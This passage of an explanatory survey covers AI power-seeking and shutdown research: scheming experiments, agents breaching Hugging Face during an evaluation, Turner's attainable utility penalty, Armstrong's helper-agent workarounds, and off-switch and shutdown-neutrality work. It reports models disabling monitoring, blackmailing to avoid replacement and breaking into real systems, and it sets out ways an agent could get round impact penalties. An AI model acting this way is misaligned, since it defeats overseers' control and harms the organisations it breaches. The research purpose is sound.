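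Other experiments suggest that the goal in the prompt strongly affects how often models scheme. *SchemeArena* (2026) tested four models with and without an explicit long-term goal. With the goal, the scheming rates were between 74 and 81 per cent, and adding pressure made little further difference. Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI systems, had earlier found a similar pattern in OpenAI's o1. According to Chin, o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent of tests when it had a strongly worded goal and in less than 1 per cent without the strong wording. Means-end reasoning would produce this pattern, but so would obedience if a model takes an emphatic goal as permission to do whatever the goal requires. To separate the two, researchers would need tests in which the goal is just as emphatic but scheming does nothing to advance it.

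Yufei He and colleagues built InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark explicitly about instrumental convergence, to find out whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe it as narrow and say that it mixes what models can do with what they tend to do. A high score on such a benchmark may show only that a model recognises a useful subgoal when a scenario points to one, not that it would pursue that subgoal unprompted.

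By the four conditions, the main experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Same subgoal under different goals? | Does it stop when it isn't useful? | Main alternative explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown during maths problems | Only maths tested | Yes, in the DeepMind version | Unclear priorities, or the model takes the shutdown for a puzzle |
| Anthropic's replacement scenario | Occurs with a conflicting goal and with no explicit goal | No, most models still blackmail | Imitation, distrust, poor reasoning |
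| Judging an upgrade (Migliarini and colleagues) | No task depends on survival | Not tested | Speaking up for an assigned role |
| Office shortcuts (Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues) | Seven goals, but a different shortcut for each | Almost entirely | Unspoken suspicion of a test, learned habits |

None of them meets all four conditions. The evidence that agents use subgoals as means is fairly good, since the behaviour nearly vanished in two very different set-ups when it stopped being useful. The evidence that unrelated goals lead to the same subgoal is much weaker. The models in these experiments are also no longer the most capable, and they differ so much from one another that it is unsafe to assume newer models will behave like any particular older one.

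### Agents that broke into real systems

Researchers designed the temptation in all these experiments, but in 2026 agents also gained access that nobody had planned to give them. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Anthropic also disclosed in July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

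In the Hugging Face attack, unlike in the experiments, the agents gained access to a real company's systems, apparently because it would help with their task. Such access resembles the resources on Bostrom's list because it is useful for many purposes besides an agent's current task. The target was also outside the evaluation, so the case doesn't depend on researchers having planted a shortcut for the agents to find.

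But the number of agents is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because all 700 were taking part in the same evaluation and trying to find out how a scorer worked, rather than pursuing different final goals. An agent asked to translate a manual or sort receipts might also never consider breaking into computers, which is much closer to the ordinary work of a cybersecurity evaluation.

The motive METR identified is also short-term. An agent that wants to understand a scorer has no further use for the access once the evaluation is over, whereas the route to disaster that Turner describes requires an agent that gains power and keeps it for later. Evidence of a longer-term aim could include agents keeping access after it stopped helping with their task, or collecting it before any task required it.

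## Penalising an agent for gaining power

If agents gain resources because resources help them achieve their goals, designers could try to penalise those gains. Turner's method for doing this is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which first led him to study the causes of convergence.

### From a conjecture to a penalty

The argument for AUP starts from the catastrophic convergence conjecture. If unaligned agents cause catastrophes by gaining power, then an agent that gains no power should not cause one. Designers could therefore give an agent an imperfect task and subtract reward whenever it changes its own power, without having to describe what people value. An instruction such as "make paperclips, but don't gain power" would rule out building lots of factories or making copies of the agent. Turner hoped that the agent would improve production in modest ways instead of doing nothing.

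The inference has the same gaps as the conjecture, so it doesn't cover an AI that causes a disaster by accident. It also assumes that the agent pursues its reward, an assumption Turner later criticised in his own early work.

Turner separated the idea, in which "power" has its everyday meaning, from any formula for it. Earlier proposals for limiting an agent's impact mostly tried to limit physical change, which requires a way to decide which changes are large. Rearranging stars that nobody can reach would be an enormous physical change, but it would leave everyone as able to get what they want as before. An AUP agent only has to consider its own abilities. Turner thought this solved the problem in concept, but said he had not fully translated the concept into a working formula.

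Rohin Shah doubted that solving the problem in concept was much of an achievement, because "be nice" and "preserve human autonomy" would also be safe instructions if someone could make an agent follow them reliably. He thought the main difference was that people might be able to define power without referring to humans. Turner later said that the idea's soundness should make us only mildly more confident that an implementation would work for a superintelligent agent.

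### The formula, and one step worked through

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced power with something an agent can calculate: how well it could do at a set of auxiliary goals. These are goals that it never has to pursue, and a computer can generate them at random. The agent's reward for taking action a in state s becomes

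R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

- R is the reward for the main task.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the most that the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then did its best at that goal.
- λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

The fraction is the average change in attainable value, as a share of what the agent could attain after doing nothing.

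Suppose a robot must reach a goal square, and its shortest route pushes a crate into a corner, where the crate will stay for good. The robot has three auxiliary goals, with these invented values:

| Auxiliary goal | Attainable after doing nothing | Attainable after the push | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Second | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Third | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 240 | 180 | 60 |

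With the paper's default λ of 0.67, the penalty for the push is 0.67 × 60/240, or about 0.17. Reaching the goal square earns a reward of 1 but ends the level. The robot can't pursue any auxiliary goal after that, so the step incurs the full penalty of 0.67, leaving 0.33. The short route earns about 0.16 in total. A detour that takes two more steps earns almost 0.33, because the discount rate of 0.996 barely reduces it. The robot takes the detour unless the extra moves carry large penalties. Without any penalties it would push the crate, since arriving sooner is worth slightly more.

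λ can be set too low or too high. In this example, the robot goes back to pushing the crate when λ is below about 0.03. When λ is above 1, the penalty for reaching the goal is larger than the reward, so the robot never finishes.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, an agent about to be switched off could escape without a penalty, because escaping would leave it able to do more than if it were switched off.

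The penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, a choice made to avoid the bad incentives that other comparisons create. If the penalty compared the world with its starting state, the agent would have a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause, for example by stopping clocks. If it compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt might afterwards put the vase back on the belt to break, because an intact vase would keep adding to the penalty.

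The chosen comparison has a weakness too, because it can penalise an agent for preventing damage that its own earlier action would cause. Krakovna and her co-authors gave the example of an agent that opens the door to leave a house, letting in wind that will break a vase. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so closing the door counts as a change and is penalised. When this problem came up on AXRP, Turner said he had no clean way to remove it while keeping the comparison's benefits.

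### Five small grid worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five levels, each small enough to fit on a few dozen squares and lasting at most 20 steps. They used 30 random auxiliary goals and recorded a side effect as a loss of 2 points that the agent couldn't see. The levels tested whether the agent would:

- push a crate irreversibly into a corner (Options)
- bump into a person pacing back and forth (Damage)
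- disable its off switch, when it would otherwise be shut down after two steps (Correction)
- rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back (Offset)
- stop a pallet that was on its way to a person (Interference).

They compared AUP with an ordinary learning agent, several variants of AUP, and relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for losing access to states of the world.

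| Agent | Levels failed |
|---|---|
| AUP, planning nine steps ahead | None |
| AUP, learning by trial and error | Correction |
| AUP, penalising only losses of ability | Correction |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Offset |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Correction, Interference |
| Relative reachability | Correction, Offset |
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

The version that passed every level had a perfect model of its world. In the Correction level, passing meant leaving the switch alone and never reaching the goal.

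The trial-and-error version failed Correction because it looked only one step ahead. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so disabling the switch early seems to change almost nothing. The paper gives a penalty of 1 for disabling it early, but comparing that with being shut down would give 250. By the paper's own definitions, the penalty of 1 should be zero, since the agent could stay on forever either way. Planning several steps ahead fixes the failure because the agent then compares a future in which it is running with one in which it is off.

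The method needed surprisingly few auxiliary goals. If the abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, it should take an enormous number of random goals to protect the crate by accident, but five were enough in Options. The comparison with relative reachability is weaker evidence for AUP than it appears from the table, because Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five levels too if it had AUP's baseline and counted gains as well as losses.

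### A larger test

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder set of tests based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours and small disturbances can spread. Wainwright and Eckersley said that AUP needed more research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried to apply AUP to such environments in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*.

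The agent earned reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. Its reward ignored green patterns, and the researchers measured side effects by how much it disturbed them. SafeLife levels have billions of possible states, too many for the old method of giving every state a random reward. Training therefore had three stages:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each screen into a single number.
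2. That number became the only auxiliary reward, and a second network spent a million steps learning how much of it the agent could earn.
3. The agent trained on its main task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing that amount. λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The main comparison was with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty. A "naive" agent lost reward for every cell that differed from its starting state.

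| Task | AUP's reward against PPO's | AUP's side effects against PPO's | Naive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | Higher | 28% | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove cells | Similar | About 75% | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Create cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward |

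The naive penalty did well on side effects in the first three tasks, where nothing moved on its own and the agent had probably caused any change to a cell. It failed when the world changed by itself. The AUP agent could also move a crate and put it back with little penalty, whereas the naive agent was penalised for every changed cell.

Some of these figures are fragile. On newly generated levels of the first task, AUP caused just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 28 per cent. The researchers also tested agents on the same levels they had trained on. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, the opposite of the grid-world result, and Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why. When they replaced the learned number with a random summary of the screen, the penalty worked well in the last task but reduced side effects only slightly in the others. Raising the final λ to 0.5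 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

Both studies are evidence that AUP can reduce side effects. We can learn little from them about catastrophe, because a SafeLife level contains nobody for the agent to disempower. Turner said that his conjecture wasn't relevant to SafeLife.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) has since applied this form of penalty to language models, replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as weaker AI models. An action's penalty is the total amount by which their scores for it differ from their scores for a cautious default action. The new method also adjusts λ automatically, which the original method had no principled way to do. If the target is harm in 5 per cent of cases, λ rises by 0.95 units after each harmful outcome and falls by 0.05 after each harmless one,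 so one harmful outcome balances 19 harmless ones. In tests on code editing and on games that record ethical violations, the rate of harm closely matched the target.

This addresses a different problem from Turner's. The overseers' scores need not measure the agent's power, so the results don't test whether limiting power prevents catastrophe. The system also adjusts after harm occurs, which is of little use against a disaster that can happen only once.

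### Penalising the agent for its own goal

For very capable agents, Turner (2020) proposed a different penalty. He first imagined using survival as the single auxiliary goal, with a reward of 1 for each step the agent is running. A highly intelligent agent would see that taking over the world or evading shutdown would make it better able to survive, so it would lose reward for both.

But the agent seeks power to achieve its main goal, and it might find a way to become far better at that goal without any measured gain in its ability to survive. Turner's example was a machine that watches the agent and, if the agent ever starts to pursue survival, limits its chance of surviving to what it was originally. The agent could then gain as much power as it liked for other purposes.

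He therefore made the main goal its own auxiliary goal. An agent can't become better able to achieve its main goal without becoming better able to achieve its main goal, so the trick of separating the two no longer works. Nor can the agent's prospects under the penalised reward exceed its prospects under the main reward, because the penalty only ever subtracts. Turner then made several further changes and arrived at this penalty:

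λ × max(V*(after a) − V*(after ∅), 0) / (V*(s) − Q*(s, ∅))

V* is the most reward the agent could earn on its main goal from a given point on, averaged over chance events. The numerator ignores any reward the action earns immediately, so the agent isn't penalised for making paperclips unless doing so makes it better at making them later. Only gains in V* are penalised, so the agent can also use up a one-off opportunity. The denominator is how much more the best plan would earn than doing nothing. Turner chose it because a very capable agent's prospects might hardly change in absolute terms, even when it takes a great deal of power from people.

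He tried the formula on the Correction level. The trial-and-error agent with random auxiliary goals had disabled its switch at every λ up to 1, while the new penalty prevented this at any λ above 0.125. He suggested choosing λ in practice by starting high and lowering it until the agent did something useful. This would be safe if catastrophic plans incurred, say, at least ten times the penalty of the most drastic plan people would want.

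### Useless or unrestrained

Krakovna and Shah both doubted that such a λ exists. They expected the agent either to do nothing or to pursue its main goal without restraint, depending on how high λ was.

A small example shows how this could happen. An agent runs a paperclip factory and counts every clip equally, whenever it makes it. It has three options today:

| Action | Clips today | Most clips possible afterwards | Penalty |
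|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Make a clip | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Buy a machine, on sale today only | 0 | 110 | λ |

If there are no later penalties, buying the machine is worth 110 − λ in total and making a clip is worth 101, so the agent buys the machine whenever λ is below 9. Suppose the agent could instead seize the world's steel supply and make a million clips. The penalty's denominator grows along with the gain, so the penalty is still λ, and only a λ of nearly a million would deter the agent. But suppose the agent's only machine breaks, and the agent must repair it today or never make another clip. The repair also incurs a penalty of λ and preserves only 100 clips, so the same λ would make the agent leave the factory idle.

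A real takeover would need many steps, each with its own penalty, so the example overstates the problem. It still shows why the method must penalise catastrophic plans much more than ordinary ones, and why this formula may not do so.

Shah thought the idea itself was the problem. Optimising for something over time largely means putting yourself in a position to get more of it later, so he couldn't see how an agent could optimise without doing that. Turner answered that a factory owner can tell a manager to make many paperclips this month without increasing production capacity or upgrading machines, and the manager can still plan ahead. Shah replied that this made sense to him only because the instruction named particular things he understood. He asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make people work longer hours or switch to steel with fewer defects. He found curing cancer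 a harder case still, because he didn't know what it would mean to cure it without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions and said he still had the intuition that the idea had some merit.

### A gain the agent already expected

Shah's other objection concerned perfect prediction. Turner had described impact as a change in how well an agent expects to do. If an optimal agent in a world without chance plans to become rich, it already expects the money, so its expectations don't change when the money arrives. The same is true of POWER.

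Turner replied that the idea of AUP concerns power as people see it, meaning opportunities that someone of roughly human intelligence could notice and exploit. A large sum of money would count as a gain by that standard, even if the agent had always known it was coming. This answers the objection to the idea, but the standard still has to be turned into a formula.

The formulas do detect some gains in power, because each compares an action with doing nothing. Shah described this as comparing the agent's real beliefs with deliberately "dumber" ones, and he expected the results to depend heavily on the environment. He thought the auxiliary goals mattered more. An agent isn't following the best plan for those goals, so its ability to achieve them can rise and fall even if it predicts everything perfectly. He considered them a good stand-in for power except in very strange cases or when a capable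 agent was trying to get around them. The version that uses the agent's own goal lacks this advantage, and Shah said he would rather use a satisficer or a quantilizer, since both are simpler.

### Harm that brings no power

Krakovna objected that the own-goal version can't prevent side effects even in principle. The agent's goal is not ours, so preserving its ability to achieve that goal needn't preserve our ability to achieve anything. She imagined an AI that earns reward for designing new viruses in a laboratory. If it let one escape and caused a pandemic, it would be no better at designing viruses, so the penalty wouldn't apply. The penalty would apply if it read biology textbooks, because they would make it better at designing viruses.

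Turner agreed that the new version would do badly on tests such as SafeLife, but he was trying to solve a different problem, which was how to stop a superintelligent system from taking over the world. He thought such a system would avoid smaller damage as long as people had power over it. The pandemic example doesn't fit that answer well, because the release is an accident and could kill most people without anyone seizing control. Krakovna said this was why she was not convinced of the catastrophic convergence conjecture.

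She also pointed out that results with random auxiliary goals are little evidence about a method that doesn't use them, and that testing a single shutdown level was far from enough to validate the new method. She proposed an environment in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. With a successful method, the agent would put the strawberry on the plate without taking over the world at some λ, rather than switching straight from taking over the world to doing nothing. Turner thought this kind of test would be a good project for someone else.

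### A helper that holds the power

Every version of AUP measures what one particular agent could do. Armstrong argued in a series of forum posts, *Subagents and impact measures*, that the agent could build a second agent and let that one have the power.

His simplest example, in an *Appendix* to the series, is a robot that earns reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end of a very long corridor. Alcoves along the way contain devices that permanently enable any robot to teleport. To discourage the robot from using them, the designers add an auxiliary goal of standing on a red button that nobody can reach without teleporting. The robot begins two steps from an alcove. If standing on the red button is worth 1 and the discount rate is 0.9, its attainable value for this goal is 0.9³, or about 0.73. Moving one step closer would raise that to 0.81. With a high enough λ, the robot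 zigzags down the corridor, always staying two steps from the nearest device.

The robot can avoid the penalty if it is given the parts to build a helper. While it builds, it stays two steps from a device and its own best route to the red button doesn't change, so it incurs no penalty. Once the helper is finished, the robot does nothing from then on. The formula compares each action with doing nothing, so the robot's penalty remains zero. The helper then walks to the alcove, gains the ability to teleport and presses the blue button.

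The same problem remains if the penalty looks further ahead. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a penalty based on what the robot could do after several steps of some fixed behaviour. The robot can program its helper to preserve the robot's original abilities while the robot follows that behaviour, and to act without restriction once the robot departs from it. The calculation assumes that the robot will follow the behaviour, so it shows no change in the robot's abilities, even though the robot actually departs from the behaviour and frees the helper.

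The penalty constrains the helper more if it is measured against a world in which the robot had never acted. Even then, the rule tends to weaken from "don't become able to press the red button" to "don't press the red button", which would let the helper gain a great deal of power.

Armstrong's general point also applies to an agent without a helper. The penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own later actions. A robot that disabled its ability to turn towards the red button could walk past the button without any measured gain in ability.

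Turner called this the main open problem in measuring impact. He had hoped that the own-goal version would solve it, since there would seem to be no point in building a helper that held down the agent's ability to achieve its main goal. Armstrong found a way around that version too, building on a point that Turner credited to a forum user named Ofer. The agent programs the helper so that they both lose a turn if the work on it finishes on time, but lose nothing extra if it finishes one turn late. At each moment, the agent then has the same prospects whether it works on the helper or pauses, so no step of the work counts as a gain. Turner basically agreed that an agent free to restrict itself could undermine the penalty. Earlier problems with AUP had turned out to come from design choices that could be fixed, and in 2020 he still expected the same of this one.

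### Turner's later view

By 2021 he was less hopeful. He told the AXRP podcast that he was inclined to think there was no clean way to penalise power within the framework of maximising utility, though he saw some chance of finding a suitable measure of an agent's ability to achieve its main goal.

He also doubted that a perfect penalty would be enough. An agent that can't gain power can't stop other people's dangerous AI systems, and it will get less done than one with a lower λ. If companies could adjust λ, each would be under pressure to allow a little more impact than its rivals, and one company going too far might be enough to cause disaster. AUP also doesn't ensure that training produces an agent that cares about the penalised reward, a problem he considered more pressing than choosing the right reward. He still thought AUP could help in modest settings, such as keeping a robot from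 breaking things, and could make some agents easier to switch off. But he would not describe a sufficiently capable AUP agent as open to correction in general, because the penalty discourages it from manipulating people only when doing so would bring it power.

Turner (2022) presents AUP in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, as a way to reduce an agent's impact, and says he has no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking. One chapter models side effects as a game in which an AI learns its true objective only after it has begun to act, so it tries to stay able to do well at a range of plausible objectives. This approach depends on people still being able to tell the AI what they want.

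## Making an agent neutral about being shut down

AUP penalises an agent for gaining almost any kind of power. Other researchers have tried to remove only one convergent subgoal, avoiding shutdown, while keeping the agent useful. If they succeeded, people who made a mistake about an agent's final goal could still switch it off when they noticed.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

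1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or try to make anyone else press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

They doubted that penalties for resisting shutdown would be enough. An agent that still expected to gain from deceiving its programmers would look for kinds of deception that the penalty didn't cover. They wanted an agent with no reason to look for them.

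### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. A capable AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to detonation, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

One way to do this is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button. Suppose an agent expects 100 units of value from carrying on, and there is a 50 per cent chance that its programmers will press the button. For 5 units, it can hide a fault from them, which lowers the chance to 10 per cent. For the same cost, it can misbehave on purpose, which raises the chance to 90 per cent. Its best choice depends on the reward for shutting down:

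| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Hide the fault | Misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the agent hides the fault, and if it is too high, the agent provokes its own shutdown. At 100, the agent does not interfere with its programmers. But a fixed reward stops working when the agent's prospects change. If the agent won a lottery and expected 1,000 units from continuing to run, a reward of 100 would be far too low.

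Soares and colleagues therefore studied a payment that adjusts to the agent's situation. The agent has a normal goal and a separate shutdown goal, which takes over when someone presses the button. The payment, added to its score on the shutdown goal, is

E[normal goal, if nobody presses] − E[shutdown goal, if somebody presses].

E stands for the expected value, given what the agent has done so far. Whatever the agent does, it now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't sacrifice any of its normal goal to change the chance of a press.

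The agent also won't sacrifice anything to keep shutdown working, so it fails the fourth requirement. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery, and it expects 99 units if it makes the machinery obey shutdown commands and 100 if it doesn't. Runaway machinery might score minus a million under the shutdown goal, but the payment rises by enough to cancel the loss. The agent therefore builds machinery that ignores the button.

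The payment also gives the agent a reason to press its own button. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss gives the agent 10 units for heads and nothing for tails, so it expects 5 units from watching the toss. The agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the agent gets 10 units. The payment after tails matches that amount, so the agent expects 10 units either way. It therefore builds the arm, even though pressing the button doesn't change how the coin lands.

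Soares and colleagues thought a different method of calculating the compensation might remove this second problem. The problem with the machinery looked harder to fix, because compensating the agent for what it loses is central to the method. They knew of no proposal that met all five requirements. They also pointed out that "shut down" is hard to define for an agent in the middle of a construction project, since stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby.

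In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) defend the opposite design, an agent whose goal is to be shut down. If such an agent worked out how to escape people's control, it would switch itself off rather than harm anyone. It might manipulate or threaten people to get them to press the button, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious.

### A robot that isn't sure what people want

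An indifferent agent has no reason to resist or welcome shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a reason to welcome it. Their robot wants whatever its user wants but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out a plan before the user can stop it, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the user to either let it continue or switch it off.

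Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20. Being off is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, if the user stops the plan exactly when it is bad.

The robot gains 6 units by waiting rather than acting. It treats the user's decision as information, and an agent that can act on free information never expects to do worse by having it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot facing a perfectly rational user never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

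This reason to wait depends on both the robot's uncertainty and the user's judgement. Suppose the user makes the wrong decision with the same probability whether the plan is good or bad. The next table keeps the values of 10 and −20 and shows how much error the robot will tolerate before it bypasses the user:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the user never errs | Error rate above which it acts at once |
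|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of what a person wants gains nothing by asking whether it should shut down, so any chance that the person will answer wrongly is enough to make it disable the switch. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

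Mistaken confidence is dangerous because it can keep the user from stopping a bad plan. Suppose the plan has only a 70 per cent chance of being good, but the robot's programmers have led it to estimate 99 per cent. If the user errs 5 per cent of the time, the robot acts without asking, and its plan is worth 1 on average. Waiting would have been worth 6.35, because the user could have caught most of the bad plans.

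The robot can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues described an agent whose programmers tell it to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by complaining. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it isn't uncertain whether satisfaction is the right aim.

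Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies makes it less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also warned that a robot with another source of information about people's preferences might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that the robot can have new reasons to disable the switch when it and the user each see only part of the situation.

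### Why useful agents tend to care about the button

The off-switch game assumes that the robot wants to help its user. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asked which agents would leave a shutdown button alone, assuming only some general conditions on their preferences.

His agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. These actions might make the chance of a press 50, 20 and 80 per cent respectively. They affect nothing else. Thornley's first theorem has six premises:

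- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- It predicts what it would do at the next step and plans accordingly.
- It doesn't mind, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind when some of the probability moves from one to the other.
- If it likes one thing at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
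- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better.

Thornley proved from these premises that an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that prefers to shut down will reliably try to get it pressed. An agent will leave the button alone only if it has no preference between running and shutting down.

Thornley's second theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences can only rarely be indifferent between an early shutdown and a late one. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent discovers from 0 to 5 facts before either an early or a late shutdown. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the time of shutdown is fixed. If it is indifferent between 3 facts with an early shutdown and 2 with a late one, it must prefer 3 facts with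 a late shutdown to both. Each of the 6 early outcomes can therefore be paired with at most one late outcome to which the agent is indifferent. There are 36 pairs of an early and a late outcome, so the agent must have a preference in at least 30.

The third theorem concerns patience, which a useful agent needs in order to make long-term investments. In Thornley's example, an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose it is also indifferent between two ways of shutting down after finding 50 facts at the first step: shutting down immediately, or finding none at the second step and then shutting down. It must then prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first and shutting down immediately. It would therefore give up 50 facts now to prevent that shutdown, and a more patient agent would give up more.

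The first theorem doesn't apply to an agent that dislikes tampering with the button, because such an agent violates the theorem's third premise. Thornley considered training agents to have this dislike, but he thought nobody could yet be confident of the result. An agent could learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering that came up in training, and later mislead people, build a decoy button or get another agent to block the real one. Its dislike of tampering might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. Thornley pointed to the third theorem, which suggests that patient agents will sometimes sacrifice a lot to influence the button, and that sacrifice could include acting against their dislike of tampering.

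Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the theorems leave out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. Likewise, an agent that prefers to carry on might prefer to stop once asked. The request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that respects people's wishes would also rather obey a request than ignore it. Thornley had argued that it would be hard to create agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall far short of this and still care enough to avoid causing a catastrophe after an urgent warning. The theorems don't show how much trained agents will care about such warnings.

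### Preferences only between equal lengths

Thornley's own solution is to give up completeness. A person choosing between careers as a surgeon and a pianist may prefer neither. An extra £100 a year for surgeons probably wouldn't change that, though it would if she were exactly indifferent. Philosophers call this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap.

He proposes training agents to have such gaps between any two trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. Under this condition, called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent can prefer 5 facts to 4 when shutdown comes at the same time in both cases, but it has no preference between 5 facts with a late shutdown and 1 with an early shutdown. All 36 pairs in the earlier example can then be gaps. The argument about patience also fails, because it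 relied on the agent being indifferent between two trajectories of different lengths.

Suppose such an agent expects to find 3 facts if it is shut down early and 5 if it is shut down late. It could use some of its resources to make a late shutdown more likely, but it would then find only 2 facts if shut down early and 4 if shut down late. Since it would find fewer facts in either case and doesn't prefer a late shutdown to an early one, it has a reason not to use its resources this way.

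POST alone doesn't quite guarantee this, because it concerns particular trajectories and the agent chooses between gambles over them. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* therefore claims only that POST will "plausibly" keep an agent from spending resources to resist shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with a version of the off-switch game. It treats shutdown as a separate part of each option and requires the agent's preferences about shutdown and its preferences about everything else to be independent of each other.

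### Training for neutrality

Developers can't write POST directly into a neural network, so Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tried to train it into agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They used Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length.

A simplified version shows why this makes an agent vary its choices. An agent plays a game four times and can't remember earlier rounds. In each round it chooses a short or a long game, and it earns 1 point if it collects as many coins as possible in that time. Each earlier round of the same length multiplies the reward by 0.9. An agent that always chooses the long game earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 3.44 points. One that chooses at random, with equal odds, earns about 3.71 on average. Before the multiplier is applied, both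 lengths are worth the same 1 point, so the agent has no reason to favour long games for the extra coins.

The researchers measure two properties:

- Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one 90 per cent of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.
- Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of each game.

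In the first study, simple agents collecting coins on small grids learned to be both useful and neutral. Thornley and colleagues described this as initial evidence that the method could work for advanced agents. The agents chose between lengths at random, as the reward encouraged them to. This is the behaviour expected of an agent with no preference about length, but it doesn't show what the agent would do when it has to give something up to influence shutdown.

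Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, took up that question and extended the method to larger neural networks. On test levels, agents trained with DReST scored higher on usefulness than agents trained with an ordinary reward, by 11 per cent using the PPO algorithm and 18 per cent using A2C. The researchers also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored close to the maximum on both measures.

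The language models then faced a kind of choice that had not come up in training. They could give up something to influence when shutdown happened.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
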